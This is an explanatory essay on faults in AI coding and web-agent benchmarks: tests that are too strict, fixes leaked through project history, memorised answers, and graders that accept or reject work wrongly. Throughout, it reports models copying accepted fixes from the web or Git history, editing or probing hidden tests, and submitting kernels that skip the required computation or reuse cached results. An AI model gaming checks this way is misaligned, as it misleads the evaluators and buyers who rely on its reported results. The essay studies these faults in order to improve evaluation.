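A project may reject a patch even if it fixes the bug. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review passing patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, alongside the original human fixes. The maintainers would have rejected many of the models' patches. How many of these count as false passes depends on the definition of success, because maintainers can reject code for being untidy or breaking the project's conventions as well as for being wrong.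 Untidy patches may not matter to someone who wants to know whether an agent can fix a bug, but they matter a lot to a company that hopes to merge an agent's work without reviewing it.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

The 2024 review had aimed to remove tests that were too strict, but many remained. By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

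OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these problems had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 hard problems. The table gives OpenAI's percentages as approximate numbers of tasks and as shares of the whole benchmark.

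| Fault | Share of the 138 audited | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on one way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check for things the issue never asked for | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The other 362 tasks probably contain few tests this strict, because o3 passed them consistently, but they could still contain weak tests. Audits of failed attempts mostly find false fails, so false passes are easier to find by starting from passing patches, as *UTBoost* did.

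OpenAI illustrates narrow tests with a task called pylint-4551. The issue asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, to show Python *type hints*, which state what kind of value a variable should hold. The original solution put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. An agent could make pyreverse display every type hint correctly and still fail, because the test file stops with an error when it can't find the function.

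The example of a wide test, sympy-18199, comes from a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is always a solution, but according to the issue, the function leaves it out. For example, with n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0, but the function did not return 0.

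The pull request behind this task resolved three issues and also made the function work when p is not a prime number. The task description includes only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

A designer could fix the sympy task by adding the two missing issues to the description, which would make the task harder, or by dropping their tests, which would keep the task as described. In the pylint task, adding the function's name to the description would be enough, but a test that checked the finished diagram would be better because it would accept any working solution.

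### Fixes left in the project's history

An agent can also avoid working out a repair by finding the gold patch. Software projects keep a record of every change, usually with a program called Git. Each SWE-bench environment contains a copy of the project as it was just before the fix. The team had written code to remove later changes from the project's history, but some remained. Programmers often search a project's history for related changes, and an agent that did so could find the fix for the bug it was working on.

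A member of the SWE-bench team called the leak "a classic bug" on the discussion site Hacker News and said they had patched it. A colleague added that it had gone unnoticed partly because it seemed to affect only recent models. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist had given SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity, which includes keeping agents away from the answers.

CAISI found that agents rarely used such leaks in the runs it examined. Claude Opus 4 sometimes saw later changes in a project's history, but never the fix for its task. Agents also had internet access so they could install software, and o3 used it to read a newer version of the code in two of the 498 tasks. Even if CAISI missed several cases, the effect on these models' scores was small.

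The effect was larger for IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model. Its developer, IQuestLab, announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified and published the model's transcripts. In January 2026, readers on Hacker News and other sites pointed out that the model had been looking up future fixes. According to Wang and colleagues, it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history.

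The SWE-bench team had already closed the leak, but IQuestLab had used outdated copies of the environments, according to AiCybr's technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1*. IQuestLab repeated the evaluation with the official environments, and its *IQuest-Coder-V1-7B-Thinking* page now gives the model family's score as 76.2%. People found the mistake because IQuestLab had released its transcripts, and it would have been much harder to find if IQuestLab had published only the score.

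Evaluators can block this route themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says its environments have no network access and contain no history from after the issue. Other benchmarks have had the same fault. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* notes that users first reported it on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark discussed below. Poolside, which develops coding models, also found it in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, and to a lesser extent in SWE-bench Multilingual.

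### Fixes that models remember

Deleting the history and blocking the internet can't remove what a model learned in training. The projects in SWE-bench Verified are popular and public, and their fixes, release notes and discussions have been online for years.

OpenAI tested what models had memorised about each task by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the task's description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to vary its questions and draw out details. One AI judge rated how much each answer revealed. For the answers with the strongest signs of memorisation, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed the details.

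All three models reproduced some material from the benchmark, but OpenAI's published examples differ in how much they prove.

The clearest is Gemini's. Asked for a Django task by its identifier, Gemini gave the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. (Django is a framework for building websites.)

GPT-5.2 received a phrase from the description of another Django task, about a login function that shouldn't query the database when there is no username. It recalled the right file, function and new condition, so it had evidently seen the fix. OpenAI calls its answer the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition in the wrong place. The real fix first checks whether the username was supplied under another field name, and returns early only if there is still none. GPT-5.2's version returns before that check, so an agent that copied it would break logins that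 rely on the other field.

For a task from astropy, an astronomy library, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and several lines of the library's code. The gold patch for that task deletes those lines. They were part of the old code, which every agent receives with the task, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong signs of memorisation, so the probe can't be used to correct a score. The probe also measures what a determined questioner can extract from a model, which may not recall the same details while fixing a bug.

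Other researchers have tested for memory by withholding information that a programmer would need. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Liang and colleagues gave models the text of an issue, without any information about the project's files, and asked which file contained the bug. OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time. Some issues name a file or function, so a high score doesn't prove that the model has seen the fix. Comparing benchmarks helps, and the study found that models were far better at locating the code to change on SWE-bench Verified than on similar sets of tasks. Familiarity with the projects could explain part of that gap, even for a model that had never seen the fixes.

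### How memory gets past a strict test

Having memorized the original fix helps a model on any task, but it helps most where the tests are too strict. On the pylint task, a model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass, but without that name a repair will almost certainly fail, however good it is.

The chance of passing such a task is roughly

p × m,

where p is the chance that the agent makes a correct repair and m is the chance that a correct repair also matches the unstated detail. An agent can match it through memory, luck or a good guess about the project's conventions. For a weak agent, p is low, and improvements in skill still raise the score. For a very strong agent, p is close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on m. This helps explain how the same benchmark could be useful in 2024 and misleading by 2026.

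Suppose two equally skilled agents can each repair 90% of the bugs, but 82 of the 500 tasks have tests that reject every repair except one that matches the original. Both agents pass about 376 of the 418 sound tasks. The first has memorized nothing about the other 82 and fails them all, so it scores 75%. The second has memorized the necessary details for half of them, so it passes about 37 of those 41 and scores 83%. The gap between them is larger than the six-point rise in the best score over the half-year before OpenAI's audit.

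The numbers in this example are invented, but OpenAI observed something similar. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. Django added that parameter in version 4.1. GPT-5.2's written reasoning placed the addition at around version 4.1 or 4.2 and included the decision to implement the parameter.

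A well-read Django programmer might know this too, and such knowledge is useful to anyone who works with Django. But it doesn't help with a company's private code, and the programmer who first resolved the issue couldn't have had it.

Later scores are hard to explain without some such advantage. In April 2026, one of the benchmark's creators wrote on Hacker News that the best score had reached 93.9%. An agent with that score fails about 30 of the 500 tasks, so even if all 30 were among the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty, it must have passed more than 50 of those 82. It may have remembered the fixes, or stronger models may be better at inferring what a project's maintainers would have done. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too quick to call some tasks impossible. The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

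OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of the benchmark's overly strict tests and memorised fixes. It argued that further gains would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it asked other developers to stop reporting scores too.

### SWE-bench Pro and its own audits

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI built it from longer, more realistic tasks, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But like SWE-bench Verified, it takes its tasks from projects' past changes and grades solutions with tests, and within months three audits found the same kinds of problems in it.

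The first came in May 2026 from Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that Datacurve chose 30 tasks at random from each of SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each repair solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's grader had accepted 8.5% of the repairs the model judged wrong and rejected 24% of those it judged correct. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

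Datacurve had a stake in this result, and its AI judge could be wrong too. The sample was also small, since the 900 attempts covered only 30 tasks and their tests. But if the grader rejects 24% of correct repairs, an agent that repaired every bug correctly would score only 76%. By July the best models had passed 80.3%. They must have matched the tests' unstated requirements more often than the models in Datacurve's sample did, or else the 30 tasks were unusually strict.

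A model can match those requirements by looking up the fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 tasks, without knowing which had passed. The auditor found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Usually the model had found the accepted code on the public web, though in 9% of all attempts it had searched the project's history. Cursor's copies of the environments predated the SWE-bench team's repairs to the history.

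Cursor then removed the project history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

The loss was much smaller than the 63% might suggest. The same is true of IQuest-Coder's corrected score on SWE-bench Verified.

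| | IQuest-Coder on Verified | Opus 4.8 on Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the leak open | 81.4% | 87.1% |
| Share of passes that used the original fix | about 25% | 63% |
| Points that came from those passes | about 20 | about 55 |
| Score with the leak closed | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Points lost | 5.2 | 14.1 |

In both cases, the model lost only about a quarter of the points it had earned with the original fix once the leak was closed. It could apparently pass most of those tasks without looking anything up, so marking every copied answer wrong would have understated what the models could do. The lower scores may still overstate coding skill, because the models could have remembered some of the fixes from training.

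The leaks also distorted comparisons between models. Cursor ran a similar experiment on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, and published results for 18 model configurations. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, ranked ninth with the leaks open and last with them closed. Jain notes that the size of the effect depends on the prompt, and that agents looked for fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor has a reason to criticize public benchmarks because it promotes a private one, but it had little to gain from showing that its own model's score was inflated by 20 points.

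Developers have had trouble training this behaviour away. Daniel Vaughan's blog post *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) says that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 learned during training to read protected files and probe hidden tests. Z.ai added rules and an AI judge to suppress this, but according to the post, the behaviour persisted on the unmodified SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) dates to 8 July. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, confirming faults in 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).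 In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were faulty. Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions misled models or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Other tests accepted incomplete repairs, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the AI-assisted review found. This fault is also the most likely to have escaped both reviews, because neither examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

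OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months. Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. It had found models copying solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. This would address the mismatch between issues and tests, and the fixes wouldn't be online from the start. It would also cost far more than collecting old pull requests, and the tasks would need protection once published.

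### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Replacing a benchmark every year or two leaves buyers with no way to judge the scores in front of them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score should also publish:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed;
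- any details that the tests require but the tasks don't mention;
- what the evaluators did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

The second score could be the most useful of these. Suppose two agents each pass 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, scoring 80%. If the first passed 20 of the 82 faulty tasks and the second passed 70, then the first passed 380 of the 418 sound tasks (91%) and the second only 330 (79%). The second agent's success on tasks with unfair tests would also be a reason to check whether it had memorized solutions. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently make this comparison because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published the results of its two audits without saying which tasks it considered broken.

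Companies disclose some of these issues. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its checks had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Both companies still published the scores. They have also begun to report results on private benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair, so Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to them.

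A public list of the unstated details that tests require would help a buyer interpret a score, but it would also end up in training data, and later models could pass the strict tests by recalling it. Evaluators could keep this from affecting the main score by removing the faulty tasks from it as soon as they publish the list.

Shao and colleagues advise repeating an audit whenever the agents change, and this applies to audit trails too. An audit of SWE-bench Pro based on Opus 4.6 would have found almost nothing wrong with the open history and internet access that raised Opus 4.8's score by 14 points.

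## KernelBench and SWE-Lancer: test inputs and test files that let wrong code pass

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI models write fast *kernels*, which are programs for the graphics processors that run most AI systems. Faster kernels save computing time, but few people can write good ones. The benchmark has 250 tasks, ranging from single operations such as multiplying two matrices to complete neural networks.

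In each task, the model receives working code for PyTorch, a standard AI library, and has to write a faster version that gives the same results. SWE-bench's grader relies on tests that programmers wrote by hand, but KernelBench's grader generates its own. It fills the inputs with random numbers, runs both programs and compares their outputs, a method known as *fuzz testing*. A kernel that matches the reference on five random inputs counts as correct, and the grader then times it over 100 runs. The score is

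fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch) / (all tasks).

At p = 1, the models of early 2025 succeeded on fewer than a fifth of the tasks on average.

A weak correctness check is more harmful when a benchmark rewards speed, because leaving out part of a calculation usually makes a program faster. When a model searches for the fastest kernel the grader will accept, the search therefore favors incorrect kernels that the grader fails to reject.

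### Inputs that reveal nothing

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five inputs were enough by running 100 kernels on five inputs and then on 100 inputs. Fifty kernels were right every time and 19 gave wrong values every time. The other 31 crashed, failed to compile or produced output of the wrong size. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, so the extra inputs changed no verdicts.

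That is good evidence that five inputs do as well as 100 *from the same source*. A kernel that gives wrong answers on a fraction q of the inputs the grader might generate passes all five tests with probability (1 − q)⁵, or about 3% when q = 0.5. But if the kernel fails only on inputs the grader never generates, q is zero and it passes any number of tests.

Zhu and colleagues give two examples of functions that KernelBench's random inputs can't test. The first is the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns n numbers into n positive shares that add up to 1:

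softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)).

The mean of n shares that add up to 1 is always 1/n, so a program can ignore its input and return 1/n.

The second is relu(x − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. When x lies between 0 and 1, x − 2 is always negative, so the correct answer is always 0 and a program that returns 0 every time passes.

The two examples have different faults. Returning 1/n is correct for every input, so no correct test would fail it. The task lacks validity because it can be solved with a line of algebra and no skill at writing kernels. Returning 0 for relu(x − 2) is wrong when x exceeds 2 (at x = 5, the answer should be 3). If the kernel is meant to work on such numbers, the grader has given a false pass, which testing a wider range of inputs would prevent.

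### Fixed sizes and leftover answers

KernelBench's inputs are *tensors*, grids of numbers with one or more dimensions. The grader varies the numbers but keeps the shape fixed. A kernel that adds up a list in blocks of 256 and ignores any incomplete block at the end will be right for 1,024 numbers, which make four full blocks, but will miss the last 76 of 1,100. The grader also keeps the memory layout fixed. A matrix can be stored row by row or column by column, and a kernel that assumes one order may misread the other.

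Whether these are false passes depends on what the kernel was supposed to do. Ouyang and colleagues specify the exact input shape in each task because the best kernel depends on it, and engineers do write kernels for a single size. The block-of-256 kernel succeeds by that standard, but it would not work as a general replacement for the PyTorch function. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes declaring in advance the class of shapes that a kernel must handle and generating test inputs from the whole class.

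The order in which the grader ran the code could also let wrong kernels pass. It ran the PyTorch reference first, in the same process as the kernel under test, so the right answer could still be in memory when the kernel started. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained on KernelBench tasks, reports that the kernel could receive the same memory for its own output. A kernel that computed only half the answer would then pass, because the other half was already there. This could happen without the model looking for the answer. The paper's fix was to run the tested kernel before the reference.

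### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times on common operations. Within days, outside programmers found that some of the fastest kernels weren't performing the required computation, and Sakana acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check.

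The company's researchers later published a more cautious account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a kernel-writing system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. A single false hundredfold speedup adds about 0.5 to an ordinary average over 200 tasks. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, though, so the drop doesn't show how much the speedup was overstated on any one task.

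METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had already identified many of the flawed tasks. According to Lange and colleagues, the problems included slow reference code, outputs that barely changed between random inputs, and outputs so small that rounding errors could exceed them. Small outputs are a problem because the grader has to tolerate some rounding. If it accepts errors of up to 0.01 and every correct output is within 0.005 of zero, a program that always returns zero will pass.

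Sakana's replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting states. It covers the calculations for training a neural network as well as for running one. On these tasks the system's best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

### Where the 31 points came from

The best-known estimate of KernelBench's false passes also comes from the kernels in Sakana's first release. Zhu and colleagues sampled three kernels for each single-operation task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to find possible flaws and write a test for each. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels in the release. The share of kernels that the original grader had marked correct was 31 percentage points too high.

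This design gives good evidence that false passes were common in that collection, because the tests came from flaws in real kernels and a person had checked each test. It may have missed some false passes, since o3-mini was given only a sample of the kernels and won't have found every flaw.

This result can't show that KernelBench inflated other models' scores by 31 points, because the kernels all came from one system. That system had spent many rounds searching for speed under a weak grader, which is the process most likely to produce wrong kernels that pass. A model that writes a single kernel without feedback might produce far fewer. Zhu and colleagues also don't say how many kernels failed only on new shapes or layouts, and those kernels may have done what the original task required.

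The one faulty kernel they print raises a further doubt, because the printed code doesn't show the fault they describe. They say the kernel reads memory that nothing has filled when the processor uses more parallel workers (*threads*) than there are numbers to add. But in the printed code, a thread with no numbers to add stores a zero, so every slot the kernel later reads has been filled. The kernel may still be wrong because of code they left out, such as the part that reserves the memory, but anyone relying on the 31-point figure should check a sample of the failures.

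### Repairs to the grader

Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the group behind KernelBench, released its own fix, described in *KernelBench v0.1*, which mainly concerns timing. PyTorch had run the relu task in 0.013 milliseconds, so short a time that the overhead of starting a kernel could hide differences in kernel speed. With a larger input, the task takes 6.97 milliseconds. The group also notes that METR's quality filters had removed 43 tasks.

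*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a relu kernel by a newer model, GPT-5.5, that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. Relu leaves positive numbers unchanged, and all the test numbers were positive, so the kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times.

Zhang and colleagues added three hidden sets of inputs by multiplying the original numbers by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel has to be right on all four sets. The table shows how three programs that skip the calculation would fare.

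| Test inputs | Returns x for relu(x) | Returns 0 for relu(x − 2) | Returns 1/n for the mean of a softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from 0 to 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Multiplied by −1 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Each of the two wrong programs fails on only one set of inputs, so a designer who had added only the negative numbers would have missed the second wrong program. The third program passes on every set because it is correct. The only remedy for such a task is to remove it, and Zhang and colleagues dropped three tasks whose correct output is always zero. They deliberately did not change the input shapes, because they consider it legitimate to write a kernel for one shape.

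With the hidden inputs and a fairer speed comparison, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. Most of that fall came from turning on a faster PyTorch mode, not from catching wrong code. Users can turn this mode on with one setting, but the old comparison had left it off. On tasks that combine several operations, turning it on cut the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85. The hidden inputs mattered more on single operations, where they cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

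Other recent benchmarks add checks that go beyond the test inputs. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that some agents wrote kernels that did the calculation once, during the correctness check, and reused the stored result during the timed run. Its grader now repeats the correctness check with fresh random inputs. *CANN Bench* (2026) gives credit for speed only when its grader can confirm that the submitted kernel did the timed work. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework, on the grounds that testing a kernel alone can't fully show how it will behave in use.

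Wrong kernels may become rare once the agent's own search includes better tests. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that reruns its record-setting kernels on extreme values and on shapes outside the benchmark. Of the records it checked, 95.9% held up and 1.8% proved faulty. These rates aren't comparable with the 31 points, because the system checked only new records and was built to reject faulty ones. The result still suggests that most of the speedup a good system finds can survive a stricter test.

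### SWE-Lancer: good tests that the agent could change

SWE-Lancer has nearly the opposite problem. OpenAI built it from real freelance programming jobs that had paid a total of $1 million. Its tests run a whole user workflow, and experts checked them. Zhu and colleagues note that the designers chose these tests partly because they are harder to game than tests of single functions.

However, SWE-Lancer's test files were on a file system the agent could write to, and their protection did not prevent changes. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100% without completing a single job, however good the original tests were.

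The demonstration shows how wrong a score could be, but someone would have to search the transcripts for altered tests to find out whether any published score was wrong. Such tampering is plausible, since CAISI caught models trying to edit the tests on SWE-bench Verified. Designers can make such edits useless by restoring the test files before grading, as SWE-bench does, or by keeping the tests on a separate machine until the agent has finished.

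The checklist counts this flaw against task validity, but it fits outcome validity better, because the job isn't done and the grader passes it.

### A database that stopped storing data

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the checklist, uses another case to explain why such failures keep happening. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recounts it from a conference talk. An agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed every test, but the database no longer stored the data.

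*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a research system that uses AI agents to write a *key-value store*, a database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, the store's speed jumped. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was supposed to look up values.

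A program had computed each value in the test from its key and a short number called a *seed*, so the values weren't really random. The new database kept only the 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on request. The recomputed values matched what the test had written, so the database passed. It had so little to store that everything fitted in fast memory. Real data, such as a customer's address, can't be recomputed from a seed, so the database would have been useless in practice.

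Liu and colleagues recommend test values that the database can't reconstruct, and checks such as restarting the database to see whether the data survive. The restart alone might not be enough, since a database that saved its seeds to disk could also pass.

In another run, the agent used each key directly as a position in memory, which worked only because the keys in the test were closely packed whole numbers. Liu and colleagues would accept this design if the specification restricted real keys to such numbers. By the same reasoning, a kernel that works for only one input shape is acceptable if the specification restricts inputs to that shape.

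### Stoica's two gaps and the two validities

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, traces such failures to a *requirement gap* between what people want and what they write down, and a *model gap* between the conditions assumed in testing and those in the real world. ("Model" here means a picture of the environment, not an AI model.) The paper attributes the database failure to both gaps, because nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values it was given, and the test used predictable values.

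The model gap seems to be the main reason the test missed the fault. Liu and colleagues' example specification requires a read to return the last value written. A database that recomputes its values would break that rule once someone stored a value it couldn't predict. Changing the test values would therefore have exposed the fault without any new requirement, and adding a requirement would not have helped if the test had stayed the same.

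Krentsel and colleagues also define an *evaluation gap*, in which the grader accepts a program that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions. Their example is the weak tests in SWE-bench. How the three gaps correspond to task and outcome validity depends on what counts as success.

| Gap | Example | If success means meeting the written requirements under test conditions | If success means doing what people wanted in real use |
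|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Nobody wrote that the database must keep arbitrary values | Task validity fails | Outcome validity fails |
| Model | The test values were predictable | Task validity fails | Outcome validity fails |
| Evaluation | The tests skip a case that the requirements cover | Outcome validity fails | Outcome validity fails |

Under the narrow definition, the database succeeded at a task that didn't require the ability to build one, while under the broad definition it failed and the grader passed it anyway. SWE-Lancer's flaw fits the model gap, because Krentsel and colleagues count the isolation of the test environment among the assumptions that may be false.

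Each gap needs a different fix. Once the requirements and conditions are fixed, a mathematical proof that the program meets them can close the evaluation gap, but it can't show that they were the right ones. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) divides the problem slightly differently. It has humans approve the requirements and uses evidence from the running software to check the conditions. It also keeps the checks away from the agent that builds the program.

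Stoica's gaps correspond only partly to the two validities, because they concern whether software can be trusted, while a benchmark is meant to measure the agent that wrote it. Suppose an agent copies a maintainer's bug fix from the internet. The fix may be exactly what people wanted and may work perfectly in real use, so that neither gap is involved, but the result is no evidence that the agent can repair bugs.

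## WebArena and OSWorld: grading free-form answers and changing websites

WebArena and OSWorld test whether an AI agent can use ordinary websites and desktop programs. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting service GitLab and a map. OSWorld, which XLANG Lab released in April 2024, gives the agent a virtual computer with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the GIMP image editor. Some of its browser tasks use live websites.

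*WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that follows WebArena's grading, describes three ways to check a written answer. The grader can require an exact match with the key, search for the key anywhere in the reply, or ask a language model whether the two mean the same. For tasks that change a site, the grader reads the relevant parts of the final page. OSWorld relies on this last method, known as *state matching*, using a script for each task to compare the final files, settings or web page with the expected ones.

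### Wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail

Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's substring matching ignores irrelevant content in an agent's answer. For example, if a shop manager asks which product sold best in January and the grader only searches for the product's name, an agent can pass by pasting in the whole sales report, even though the manager still has to find the answer in it.

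A different fault affects the WebArena tasks that have no answer, for which the key is "N/A". The model judge accepted an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A", so an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena's tasks, or about 36. τ-bench has the same problem on a larger scale.

The judge could also get simple arithmetic wrong. One task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer in the key is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge accepted it. If the walk does take 45 minutes, the key implies a drive of 18, so the agent may have dropped a digit. A program searching for "63" would have rejected this answer, but also a correct one such as "45 minutes and then 18".

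Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's grading overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. They don't say how much each fault contributes.

More recent audits found large errors in the other direction, with graders failing runs that had succeeded. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, tested GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset in four configurations and reviewed every failed run by hand. About 10% of these failing grades were wrong, often because the grader had rejected a correct answer over its format. Correcting them raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

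In one pair of configurations, the errors also made a higher action limit appear to hurt the agent. It scored 29.7% with a limit of 15 actions and 26.1% with a limit of 25. After the corrections, the scores were 35.2% and 34.5%, a difference of one task.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs scored as failures across five benchmarks and found that 5 of the 23 from WebArena had succeeded. In one, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. With only 23 runs, the true share of failures that were wrongly scored could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%, so this result is compatible with the 10% that Gan and colleagues found.

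Neither audit checked the runs graded as passes, so their corrections could only raise scores. If GPT-5.5 also gained between 1.4 and 5.2 points from false passes, its original score was still too low, though perhaps by very little. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks and likewise found that rule-based graders tend to undercount successes.

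### Websites that changed after the benchmark was built

Many of the grading scripts for OSWorld's browser tasks found information on a live page through its HTML, the code that defines the page's structure. These scripts could break when a site later changed, which no check at release could have caught. For example, a script might read the price from an element with a particular label. If the site's owner renames that label, a person sees the same page, but the script finds nothing and fails the agent.

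Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. They report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in that section.

The 28-point figure is probably a maximum. Thirteen of the 46 tasks (28.3%) were broken, so UI-TARS could have lost 28 points only if it would otherwise have passed all 13. An agent that would otherwise pass 40% of them would lose about 11 points. The effect on the overall OSWorld score is smaller, because 13 of its 369 tasks are worth at most 3.5 points.

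The website changes made agents look worse than they were, whereas the best-known faults in τ-bench, KernelBench and SWE-Lancer made them look better. An agent tested a year after the benchmark's release faced more broken tasks than one tested in the first week, even though nobody had edited the benchmark, so progress could look slower than it was.

Changes to a website can break either task validity or outcome validity. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) gives many examples, some of which appear below with their likely effects.

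| What changed | Likely effect on a capable agent | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| Apple altered the web address of its product comparison page | It makes the right comparison, but the grader doesn't recognise the address | Outcome validity |
| speedtest.net removed the option to export results as a file | It can't do the task | Task validity |
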